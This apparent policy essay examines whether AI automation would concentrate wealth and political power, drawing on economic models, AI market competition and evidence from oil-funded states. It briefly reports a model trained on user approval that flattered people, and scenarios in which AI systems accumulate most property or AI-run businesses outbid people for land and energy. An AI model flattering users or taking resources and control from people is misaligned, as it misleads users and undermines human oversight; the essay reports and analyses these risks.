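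Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate wealth forever. He said that past industrialists built fortunes partly to be admired, and then bought things or paid for libraries. Patel answered that they spent their money because they were going to die, and that someone who lived much longer, or who found a trust that would faithfully keep investing after their death, could accumulate wealth indefinitely. Imas agreed that if wealth became concentrated enough, a few exceptional people could determine the outcome, and said he had no answer to that.

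Fortunes have broken up because their owners died, heirs spent the money and investors guessed wrong. AI could plausibly change all three, so this is probably the weakest part of the historical case against concentration.

### Whether the owners would stay the owners

If Albrecht is right that capital may stop growing before workers' share of income reaches zero, people could still save from their wages, and some could still become rich by working. But wealth could still concentrate among the owners. In his model, investment stops when the return on capital, after wear, has fallen to the return savers require to put off spending. If one owner will accept 3% and another wants 5%, then at 4% the first will keep buying machines while the second sells some and spends the money.

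Albrecht also objects to the remedy that Trammell and Patel propose, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half, machines must earn 8% before tax. Investors will therefore build fewer of them, and workers with less equipment will produce and earn less. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more machines firms will give up when the tax makes them more expensive to use. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. Albrecht's objection is strongest during the decades when most people still live on wages, because a tax can't lower wages much further once they are close to zero.

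In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks they left several of them unstated. People would have to survive, keep control of their investments and remain the main owners of capital. Governments would have to keep respecting private property, even if one person claimed a galaxy.

Mowshowitz doubts that people would remain the main owners. He thinks that if the law let AIs own property, the AIs instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with most of it. If the law didn't, AIs would find it hard to trade, or the system of property would stop working properly. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay wrote that rapid progress creates new kinds of capital, and that AIs would know about them before people did.

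Trammell and Patel consider that the rich could entrench themselves, but they assume that property rights continue, to work out what would follow. Mowshowitz's objection makes it less likely that today's shareholders would own the wealth of the future, but it doesn't make an equal future more likely, because without property rights, whoever had the most force could take the machines. He expects that a democracy with real control would redistribute a great deal, and that a small group in control would give something away but keep its power.

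He also questions whether inequality would be so bad in itself. He would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and ageing had ended. But he thinks people often have good reason to fear inequality, because wealth can buy power.

Piketty, whose theory Trammell and Patel adapted, says that politics influences the concentration of wealth more than any natural tendency does. He told Stateline that the rise in the top 1%'s share was "all due to policies". If the very rich take over the state and pay little tax, he said, they can easily accumulate a lot, but history suggests that politics can change quickly. The fall in the top share after 1929 supports his view. During part of that period the United States had high income taxes and many people disapproved of very high executive pay, although owners then also needed workers.

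### Why poor countries could stop catching up

Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who could produce much more with better equipment and methods, and they could import both. Rich countries already used the best technology, so they could grow only by improving it. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), who point out that poor countries lose this advantage when machines can replace workers.

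Suppose one country has $5,000 of capital per person and another has $200,000. Today a clothing company might build a factory in the poorer country because wages are lower there. If the factory needed no workers, lower wages would not be a reason to build there. If capital per person grew at the same rate in both countries, the richer one would still have 40 times as much. If its owners saved more or earned higher returns, the gap would widen, as it did between the two owners in the table.

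Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But foreigners own many of the natural resources in poorer countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned every natural resource, it would probably be a long time before they received more than the roughly 5% of global income that now goes to the owners of natural resources.

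Patel asked Imas and Trammell what India or Nigeria should do if they don't make AI models or the chips that run them. Trammell thought they should start investing in AI and its supply chains now, either through a national fund or by helping citizens buy shares. Savings could grow quickly if returns were very high. At 30% a year, $500 per person would become about $95,000 in 20 years.

Governments would have to buy the right shares. Imas thought this might be easy if AI turned out to be like electricity, which mostly benefited its users. Most successful companies would then benefit from AI, so a country could buy shares across the whole market, and its own firms could use AI models that developers had released for anyone to run. Picking the right shares would be much harder if a few private companies kept the gains.

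Trammell would still spend some money on training people, in case AI took much longer than expected to replace them. Patel was less hopeful, since countries are often poor partly because their schools are bad. Imas pointed out that poor countries have sometimes skipped a stage of development, as Nigeria did with mobile banking, which is more common there than in Germany. Even a country that invested early and well might not catch up, because savings in richer countries would be growing at least as fast.

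## Whether one AI company could capture most of the gains

Full automation would not by itself let a few AI companies keep most of the gains. AI companies own only a little of the world's capital, and labour's share of income could shrink to almost nothing while the companies that train AI models had profit margins about as low as supermarkets'. If a few AI companies did keep most of the gains, buying shares across the whole market would be a poor way to share in them.

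### When an AI company earns a rent

Suppose a firm pays a clerk £50,000 a year, and an AI can do the same work with £5,000 of computing. If the firm switches, the clerk loses the job and somebody gains £45,000 a year. If only one company has an AI this good, it can charge nearly £50,000 and keep nearly all of the gain. The gain is then AI rent, meaning income above the cost of supplying AI, which the company can collect because no rival has an equally good AI. If a second company does have one, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to £5,000. The firm then keeps nearly all of the gain, or passes it on to customers if it has competitors of its own.

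Most real cases lie in between, partly because of open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them without paying a fee. The best ones are some months behind the leading private models. Suppose a free model does £42,000 worth of the clerk's work and also needs £5,000 of computing. The firm can gain £37,000 by using the free model, so it won't pay more than £13,000 for the better one.

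| Situation | Highest price for the best AI | AI rent | Gain to the firm using AI | Paid for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | £50,000 | £45,000 | £0 | £5,000 |
| Free model slightly behind | £13,000 | £8,000 | £37,000 | £5,000 |
| Equally good rival | £5,000 | £0 | £45,000 | £5,000 |
| Free model slightly behind, dearer computing | £28,000 | £8,000 | £22,000 | £20,000 |

With a free model slightly behind, the AI company's rent is £8,000, the difference between what the two models' work is worth. In the last row, chip makers and cloud companies have quadrupled their prices. The AI company still earns £8,000, and the firm that uses the AI bears the increase. An AI company with no rivals would bear the increase itself, and its rent would fall from £45,000 to £30,000.

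Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, expect something like the last row. They think new frontier models, the most capable at any moment, become commodities within months. So they expect the most lasting wealth to go to whoever controls the scarce positions that AI has to pass through to be useful. Their precedents are Gutenberg, who went insolvent, and the men who made great railway fortunes without building a locomotive. If they are right, AI could still make a few owners extremely rich, but those owners might not be AI companies.

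### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, and if somebody built one, competition would push the price so low that neither factory would earn back its cost.

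Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, consider parts of the AI supply chain already monopolistic or oligopolistic. People who expect such concentration argue that training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost falls as one company serves more people. They also argue that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users.

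Goldstein and Salib accept that training is expensive but argue that the market is large enough to support several companies that each spend $1 billion on it. By their figures, GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion to train, while serving OpenAI's users cost perhaps $5 billion a year and OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that a company just behind the frontier can spend far less. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a much better one, V3, for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. They give two reasons. Better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months. And performance rises so slowly with computing power that a company can use far less computing power and lose only a little performance.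 If doubling performance takes 1,000 times the computing power, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power gets about 79% of the leader's performance.

Falling costs can't help followers much within six months, which is roughly their estimated lag behind the leader. If costs halve every eight months, a $1 billion training run still costs about $600 million after six months, and $125 million after two years. Quick followers therefore have to settle for slightly worse models or learn from the leader, for instance by training on its model's answers. If the leader kept its best model for its own use, followers would have no answers from it to train on.

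How much more customers would pay for a slightly better AI depends on the job. An AI that gets each step of a 100-step task right 99.9% of the time completes the whole task without a mistake about 90% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so only about 37% of the time. A follower's model that is nearly as good on single steps could be far less useful for long projects, where full automation would matter most. The leading company could therefore earn more rent than the comparison of training costs suggests.

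Goldstein and Salib have a stronger case on data. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. The supply of good practice problems limits progress, and engineers can build these problems without any users. More user data can even do harm. OpenAI found in 2025 that training on users' approval had made a model flatter people.

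The market itself also shows signs of competition. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model. In 2017, none of the other three looked like a threat to Google, which had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. People also like different models for different things, so several companies can keep customers even when one model is better on average. Barnett (2026), a legal scholar's article and not the work of the Epoch AI researcher who forecast wages, also finds that large AI platforms face significant competition and sees little basis for antitrust action yet.

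Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario in which world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045 and four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy. Each company has $10 trillion in annual revenue, but competition keeps profit margins at around 1%, the level of American grocery shops, so each earns $100 billion. Their combined profits are about 0.06% of world output. Goldstein and Salib don't claim that this is the most likely future, and they add that other companies in the supply chain, such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, could take the gains. Nvidia's margins are high too, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with it.

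Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition favours large companies. Anyone can copy information at almost no cost, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and only a company large enough to exploit information at scale can profit from it. They expect merged companies to be worth more than their parts, with no natural limit to consolidation. They also doubt that open-weight models will prevent this, because private models may keep their lead and because making money from a free model may still take a lot of capital. The second reason doesn't support the idea that one AI company would capture most of the gains, though, since any large firms could own that capital.

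### An economy with a lasting AI rent

Because there is no mature AI industry to observe yet, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that the leading AI company keeps a rent and simulates what follows. The model economy has 2,000 households, a firm, a government and a foreign sector, and every payment one of them makes is received by another. The firm has two halves, one where workers in routine jobs use robots and one where workers in cognitive jobs use AI. Machines take over tasks on a preset timetable until they do about 95% of the tasks in the robot half and 99% in the AI half.

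In Leonard Wossnig's simulation, a foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee on top of the cost of computing and labour. Wossnig set this fee at 25% of the value added by the AI part of the economy, which produces roughly half of the country's output. The fee should therefore be about an eighth of total output (0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%), and in the simulation it is 13.1%.

The company's rent can grow in two ways. It may be able to charge more as its AI becomes harder to do without, or firms that run mainly on AI may displace the others, raising AI's share above half.

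| Assumption | AI rent as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 13% | about 70% |
| Rising pricing power | about 25% | 82% |
| AI half takes a growing share of output | about 20% | 95–99% |
| Both | approaching 50% | 95–99% |

Foreign ownership climbs this high because the foreign company spends its rent on the country's assets. The basic version of the model has no trade in goods, so the company can't take its rent any other way. If it takes the whole rent as goods instead, it ends up owning none of the country's capital, but less is invested at home and output falls to roughly 70–75% of what it would otherwise be. Wossnig thinks the real outcome lies between these two cases, so even when the fee is fixed, foreign ownership could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

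If the AI company is domestic, as it would be for the United States, the rent stays in the country and makes wealth less equal. In the model, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60, compared with 0.54 when foreigners own the AI. The richest tenth hold 47% of wealth instead of 44%, but the share of the richest 1% stays at about 17% because the model divides the rent among all shareholders in proportion to their shares. A real AI company with a few large owners would give more of the rent to the very richest.

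In the model, competition removes the rent, and foreign ownership falls from 69% towards zero. Labour's share of income barely rises, because the fee had come partly out of other owners' profits. Similarly, in the clerk's case, competition between AI companies cut the price of the AI but did not help the clerk.

The effect of a tax on AI depends on what is taxed. In the basic version, a 15% tax on income from robots raises 1.5% of output and leaves foreign ownership at 64%, because robots earn only an ordinary return. A 10% levy on AI's value in the country raises 3.7% of output and lowers foreign ownership to 51%. A 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves the country, with the proceeds paid to residents, lowers foreign ownership to 40%. The levy and the licence fee tax would raise less if the company could book its income elsewhere, but the robot tax wouldn't, because it falls on machines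 in the country where they work. When Wossnig combined the taxes, they raised 7.6% of output, which fell to 5.3% when the company was made better at moving its income.

These percentages follow from assumptions that Wossnig chose. The 25% fee is loosely based on estimates that American firms' average markup over the cost of making one more unit rose from about 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016, and economists dispute those estimates. Wossnig says a lasting rent is a bet on the future, since the leading AI companies currently lose money. With a 1% fee, the same multiplication gives a rent of 0.5% of output. The simulation can show what a rent would do and which taxes would reach it, but it can't settle the disagreement with Goldstein and Salib, because the level of competition is one of its inputs.

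### Whether a lead would widen

Rivals that stay six months behind the leading AI company limit its excess profits only if a six-month lead doesn't matter much. It might matter a great deal if AI does AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If AI makes research ten times as fast at both, the follower still reaches every point six months after the leader, but those six months now contain five years of progress at today's pace. A free model that far behind might do very little of what customers wanted, and the leader could charge almost as much as a monopolist. The gap in progress would shrink again when research slowed down. The follower would fall more than six months behind only if something else happened, such as the leader winning the revenue that would have paid for the follower's chips.

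The late-2026 evidence on whether research is speeding up is mixed:

- **Anthropic.** METR, an independent evaluator that had access to the company's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that its models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of this probably comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In November it declared that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.
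- **OpenAI.** In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For writing the code that serves models to users, the figure was 25%.
- **Google DeepMind.** In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

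In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. One model's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the other's achieved 2%.

If METR's estimate is right, a six-month lead is now worth about a year of progress at the old pace. That helps a leader, but much less than the tenfold case would, and it is only one company's figure. The results don't show one company pulling away. In June, Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another (*Could a company overpower nations?*, 2026). Cotra thinks the situation would be extremely precarious in an intelligence explosion, even if the AI systems did what their owners wanted. Noah Smith has grown sceptical that debates about AI safety should centre on an intelligence explosion (*Does it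 really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, 2026), and in September he published a guest post by Ramez Naam arguing that one isn't imminent.

### Outgrowing the world

A company could end up with most of the world's output without a monopoly or an exceptional profit margin if it grew faster than everyone else for long enough. Tom Davidson of Forethought discussed this possibility for a country in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

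Suppose one company or country has 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.30 / 1.03, or about 1.26, each year. After 10 years it has 9% of world output, after 15 years 25%, after 20 years slightly more than half, and after 30 years 92%.

| Starting share | Its growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to reach half |
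|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3% | 20 |
| 1% | 100% | 3% | 7 |
| 1% | 30% | 15% | 37 |
| 1% | 19% | 3% | 32 |
| 0.05% | 30% | 3% | 33 |

In the earlier example, 19% is the growth rate of the owner of self-copying machines after copper became five times as expensive. For comparison, Goldstein and Salib treat 10% a year, which Korea and China reached in recent decades, as fast growth for a whole economy.

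Several things have to stay true for all 20 years:

- The company keeps growing at 30% while its output multiplies by 190, which means finding enough energy, land and materials.
- No rival reaches the same growth rate. A company that grew at 30% for ten years and then at the same rate as everyone else would stay at 9%.
- The owners reinvest most of what the company earns.
- Suppliers don't raise their prices enough to take the gains, and governments don't tax, break up or seize the company.
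- The rest of the world stays slow, even though it could buy AI.

The last condition is the hardest for an AI company to meet. Selling its AI to everybody helps its customers grow faster too, but if it keeps the AI to itself, it loses that revenue and has to pay for its own factories, mines and power stations some other way. Once the company produced more than half of world output, other people couldn't buy everything it made even if they spent their whole income on it, so it would have to use the rest itself, as a self-sufficient owner does.

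A country has fewer of these problems, because it already has mines, farms and factories and can grow by using its own AI in them. The United States also starts with far more than 1% of world output. It is therefore easier to imagine a country outgrowing the world than one of its companies doing so.

### Where AI companies are now

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, and had hardly changed in two months. Goldstein and Salib put world output at about $110 trillion, so OpenAI's revenue was equal to less than 0.05% of it. That figure overstates OpenAI's share, because a company's contribution to output is only the value it adds to what it buys from others. In the third quarter OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about $2 for every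 $1 it earned. Much of what AI companies spend goes to cloud companies and chip makers.

*Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which disclosed a net loss of $80.7 billion (the column doesn't give the period) and about $657 billion of infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic has to pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the computing. These sums make entering the business look much harder than a $1 billion training run does, although much of the computing would serve customers and so grow with sales. Anthropic also has to pay its suppliers before its shareholders receive any of its income.

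Investors expect large profits, but nothing close to most of the world's gains from AI. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If shareholders wanted annual profits equal to 5% of that value, the company would need to earn $100 billion a year, about 0.1% of today's world output. Each of the four companies in Goldstein and Salib's scenario earns the same amount.

AI companies' market shares are hard to compare. Reports in September put OpenAI's revenue at $70 billion, but that figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's accounts do. How those sales are counted makes enough difference to change how dominant OpenAI appears. Revenue figures also leave out people who run free models. Wossnig cites a venture-capital partner's estimate that perhaps a fifth to a third of the start-ups the firm sees run on open-weight models, and that about four in five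 of those use a Chinese one. OpenAI has released its own open-weight models, and its chief executive said this was a response to the prospect of the world building on Chinese ones.

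## Whether governments would still depend on their citizens

A government could tax the owners of AI and share the money out, however the owners divided the income among themselves, and in a democracy voters could insist on it. Anyone who expects the owners to rule has to explain why voters would lose that power. One explanation, which doesn't require a coup or a plot, is that governments listen to ordinary people largely because they need them to pay taxes, keep the economy running and fight. On this view, governments could stop listening if machines did the work and the fighting and their owners paid the taxes.

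Colonial Virginia is a small example of how governments have depended on their people. After settlers rebelled in 1676, the governor, William Berkeley, confiscated the property of suspected rebels, and many other settlers hurried to move their belongings out of the colony, according to an article published by CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade. Royal commissioners feared that Virginia would become poor. Berkeley lost his post, and a new system divided power between the elected assembly and a governor from outside. The settlers got a say because their departure would have hurt the empire, while enslaved people, who could not leave, got none.

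### Democracy as a bargain

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a general model of this kind of bargain in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A rich elite rules a poorer majority. The majority can revolt, which destroys part of the economy but lets them divide what is left among themselves. Suppose the elite and the majority each receive 500 of a total income of 1,000 a year, and a revolt would permanently destroy 40% of the total. The majority would have 600 a year after a revolt, so the elite has to give them at least 100 a year to prevent one.

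In the model, a promise by the elite to pay the majority 100 a year isn't believable, because the threat of revolt doesn't last. If dangerous unrest comes about one year in four, the elite has no reason to pay in the other three. Even if it gave up 300 of its 500 in each dangerous year, the majority would average only 75 a year, less than a revolt would win them. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise believable, because voters can tax the elite in quiet years too.

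The elite can also use force, and it shares power only if repression would cost it more than the 100 a year that democracy would. The cost of repression includes soldiers' pay, idle factories and the risk that the soldiers change sides.

Some British history fits the idea that governments share power when they fear revolt or need their citizens. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832, said his reform was meant to prevent revolution, and in 1918, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers, Parliament roughly tripled the electorate. But the economists Lizzeri and Persico (2004) explained the nineteenth-century reforms without any threat of revolt. They argued that much of the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to compete by providing things like sewers and clean water instead of handing out favours. If they are right, some elites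 share power because they expect to gain from it.

### What automation would change

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied the bargain theory to automation in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021). He first explained why industrialisation might have favoured democracy. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, because a government can easily divide up an estate. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners gained from tax-funded schools because they needed educated workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, armies recruited from the whole population, and a strike in one industry could stop several others.

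Under full automation, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and owners would no longer profit from schools that train workers. Owners would also have more to lose from democracy, because voters would be more likely to redistribute wealth. Many people would depend on welfare payments, nobody could easily claim to have earned a fortune by working, and redistribution would disrupt production less.

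In the invented example, suppose automation leaves the majority with 5% of income. Total income stays at 1,000 to keep the comparison simple.

| | Economy that needs workers | Automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Elite's income | 500 | 950 |
| Majority's income | 500 | 50 |
| Majority's income after a revolt | 600 | 600 |
| What the elite must give up to prevent a revolt | 100 | 550 |
| Assumed cost of repression | 150 | 20 |

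In the first column the elite shares power, and in the second it represses the majority. It would do so even if repression still cost 150, because a settlement now costs so much more. So the pessimistic result doesn't depend entirely on cheap robot police, though they make it worse. The result does depend on the majority wanting to revolt over their share of income. If growth made everyone comfortable, the majority might not revolt, and the elite could keep the peace with gifts without giving anyone a vote.

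Garfinkel also pointed out that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all have been dictatorships, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred years. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece. He put the chance at about four in five that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years. A reader objected that he gave no statistics on how often such trends reverse, and Garfinkel agreed that nobody has a good database of them. His economic argument is therefore stronger than his historical one, although he admits that it misses many cases and leaves out culture. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues similarly that modern democracies grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

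### Who would pay for the state

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think that states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or otherwise. They call the loss of the first reason the intelligence curse. Once AI brings in the money, spending on schools, roads and fair courts no longer pays for itself.

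A government would have to lose much of its present income for this to happen. In fiscal year 2025 the US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion. About a third came from payroll taxes, which fall on earnings, and about half from the individual income tax. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income that Americans report on their tax returns, so very roughly two-thirds of federal revenue comes from people's work. Corporation tax brought in about 9%. Drago and Laine put the average share for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 11.5% in 2022.

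A government needn't become poorer when wages fall. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. It taxes wages at 20% and owners' income at 10%, so it collects 12 from workers and 4 from owners. AI then triples total income and cuts labour's share to 5%. At the same tax rates, the government collects 3 from workers and 28.5 from owners. Its revenue has almost doubled, while workers' share of that revenue has fallen from 75% to less than 10%. If half the workers went on strike and every machine kept running, the government would now lose less than 5% of its revenue, compared with more than a third before.

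Drago and Laine use this reasoning to answer people who expect jobs that need a human touch to survive. They write that parents may well want human teachers, but the state that pays those teachers would no longer get any return on the money. This answer leaves out parents' votes, and schooling hasn't always been an economic investment. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience. A government that didn't need skilled workers might still want schools for that purpose.

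### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond taxes. People influence large systems like the economy and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly just by being needed. American consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of income, so firms make coffee, houses and medicine for people without anyone instructing them to. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

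AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens through small steps that each make sense. A firm that waits for managers to check AI's choices of suppliers and investments loses customers to one that doesn't. A government under pressure from foreign rivals has similar reasons to let AI run its offices. Kulveit and colleagues describe three things that tie a state to its citizens: tax revenue, the people who staff the police and army, and the law. People now use discretion when they write, interpret and enforce laws. If AI drafted laws and advised on them, the rules could become so complicated that nobody could deal with the state without an AI.

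They don't expect one system to correct problems in the others. If a government taxed AI companies and sent everybody a payment, this would replace lost wages, but people would then rely on whoever held office, as Imas feared, while the state would no longer rely on them for income. Companies that gained from automation could also spend some of their profits on changing laws and opinions, as tobacco companies did for decades.

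Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are rich and still vote, but their choices hardly affect what happens. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't get what they need to live. Neither outcome requires a ruling elite. If firms that hand decisions to AI keep outcompeting those that don't, the owners could lose control too, which counts against the idea that a few people would end up ruling.

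The argument that AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens rests on reasoning and comparisons, because no society has yet stopped needing people. AI could also strengthen citizens. *AI and democracy* (2026), by the economist Lionel Page, describes a good scenario in which ordinary people use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help voters use the power they have, but it wouldn't give governments a new reason to need them.

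### What oil money did to politics

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of whether governments funded by AI would still depend on their citizens. A government funded by oil can do without much of its citizens' tax money, and so could one funded by AI. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, accounting for income, religion, region and other factors. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross estimated that oil alone lowered the democracy score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. He found some support for three explanations. Oil governments could tax little and spend a lot, they could pay for larger security forces, and their people were less likely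 to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to go with demands for a political voice.

Kevin Tsui (2011) studied oil's effect on democracy using the timing and size of oil discoveries, since governments can't easily choose when they will find oil. He estimated that a country that discovered 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq, was almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than it would have been on its earlier path.

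Haber and Menaldo (2011) disagreed. They argued that comparisons between countries can't fully account for the many ways oil states differ from others. A country may have had a weak state and a powerful ruling family long before anyone drilled there. So they followed each country over time, some from as early as the nineteenth century, and tested whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests resource income was associated with more democracy. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, when it was already one of the world's largest oil exporters.

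Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect of oil changed during the period the long records cover. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect that money themselves, and from about 1980 oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This seems the best reading of the dispute because it accounts for both sets of results. It also suggests that the effect depends on whether the government itself receives the money, so a privately owned AI company might have a different effect from a state oil company.

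Oil hasn't always made people poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, wrongly states that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, each had the same autocrat for decades, and both later had about $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from the danger rulers faced. Oman's rulers faced a serious armed rebellion in the 1970s and spent money on winning people over. The bargain survived there because people could still threaten the ruler, although they gained hospitals and schools rather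 than power.

### Norway, Alaska and the order of events

Norway had long been a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found its large oilfields in 1969. It remains one of the world's most democratic countries, and its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, when Drago and Laine wrote. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared countries that discovered oil with combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most became less democratic after the discovery, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

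Alaska comes closer to being a democracy that can do without its people's taxes. Oil has at times supplied nearly 90% of the state government's general revenue, and Alaskans have paid no state income tax since 1980. They still vote governors out of office. When one governor halved the yearly oil payment to residents in 2016, the next election was largely about restoring it. But Alaska is subject to federal courts and a federal constitution that don't depend on its oil, so we can't infer from it what a whole country would do. Goldberg, Wibbels and Mvukiyehe (2008) studied American states over 73 years and found that those richer in oil and minerals tended to have less competitive elections and slower growth. This suggests that resource money can weaken democratic politics a little without ending it.

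Together, the studies suggest that oil mostly protects governments that are already undemocratic. The United States and other established democracies would face AI roughly as Norway faced oil, with voters, parties and courts already in place. China's leaders would be in the position of the rulers oil has tended to help.

### Where AI income differs from oil income

Even the richest oil states need engineers, dock workers and police, and they often give their citizens government jobs to keep them loyal. An automated state might not need any of them. Norway's record may also owe something to the 70% of state revenue that doesn't come from oil, much of which comes from people at work. No democracy has yet operated with almost no revenue from people's work.

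Oil also runs out or loses value, so its owners have a reason to prepare to do without it. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which eased restrictions on women while trying to build other industries. The share of Saudi women in the workforce has roughly doubled since 2016. A government that expects its income from AI to grow forever has no similar reason to make its people productive.

Governments would also have less control over income from AI than over income from oil. An oilfield can't move, so a government that controls the land controls the income, but AI companies can book their profits abroad, as in Wossnig's simulation, and build their next data centre elsewhere. A government that lives on AI taxes might therefore have to please the companies as it once had to please its people, and citizens would then lose influence to the companies' owners rather than to officials.

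### Votes, courts and the power to disrupt

People keep their voting rights when their wages fall. Most American pensioners no longer work, and they can neither strike nor fight. But about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, and politicians are very reluctant to cut their pensions. This shows that a group can keep its influence through votes alone, at least in a democracy where other people work. It is weaker evidence about a country where nobody works, because today's workers expect to become pensioners and will defend the pensions they hope to receive.

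Rich democracies have also rarely collapsed. Przeworski and Limongi (1997) examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years with incomes above $6,055 per person (in 1985 dollars), and none of them fell, while 39 of the 69 poorer democracies did. AI would make countries much richer, so if wealth protects democracy, the protection should increase. If democracy is protected by an economy in which workers are valuable, the protection should disappear. These figures can't show which explanation is right, because every rich democracy in the sample needed its workers. Qatar and Kuwait grew rich by selling oil and gas but never became full democracies, which is some evidence against the wealth explanation.

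Democracies also weaken for reasons unrelated to automation. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026), which uses figures from the V-Dem research project, the world recently had fewer democracies (88) than autocracies (91) for the first time in twenty years. Governments needed workers and taxpayers throughout that decline. Needing citizens evidently isn't enough to keep a government democratic, so no longer needing them may not be the main thing that would end a democracy.

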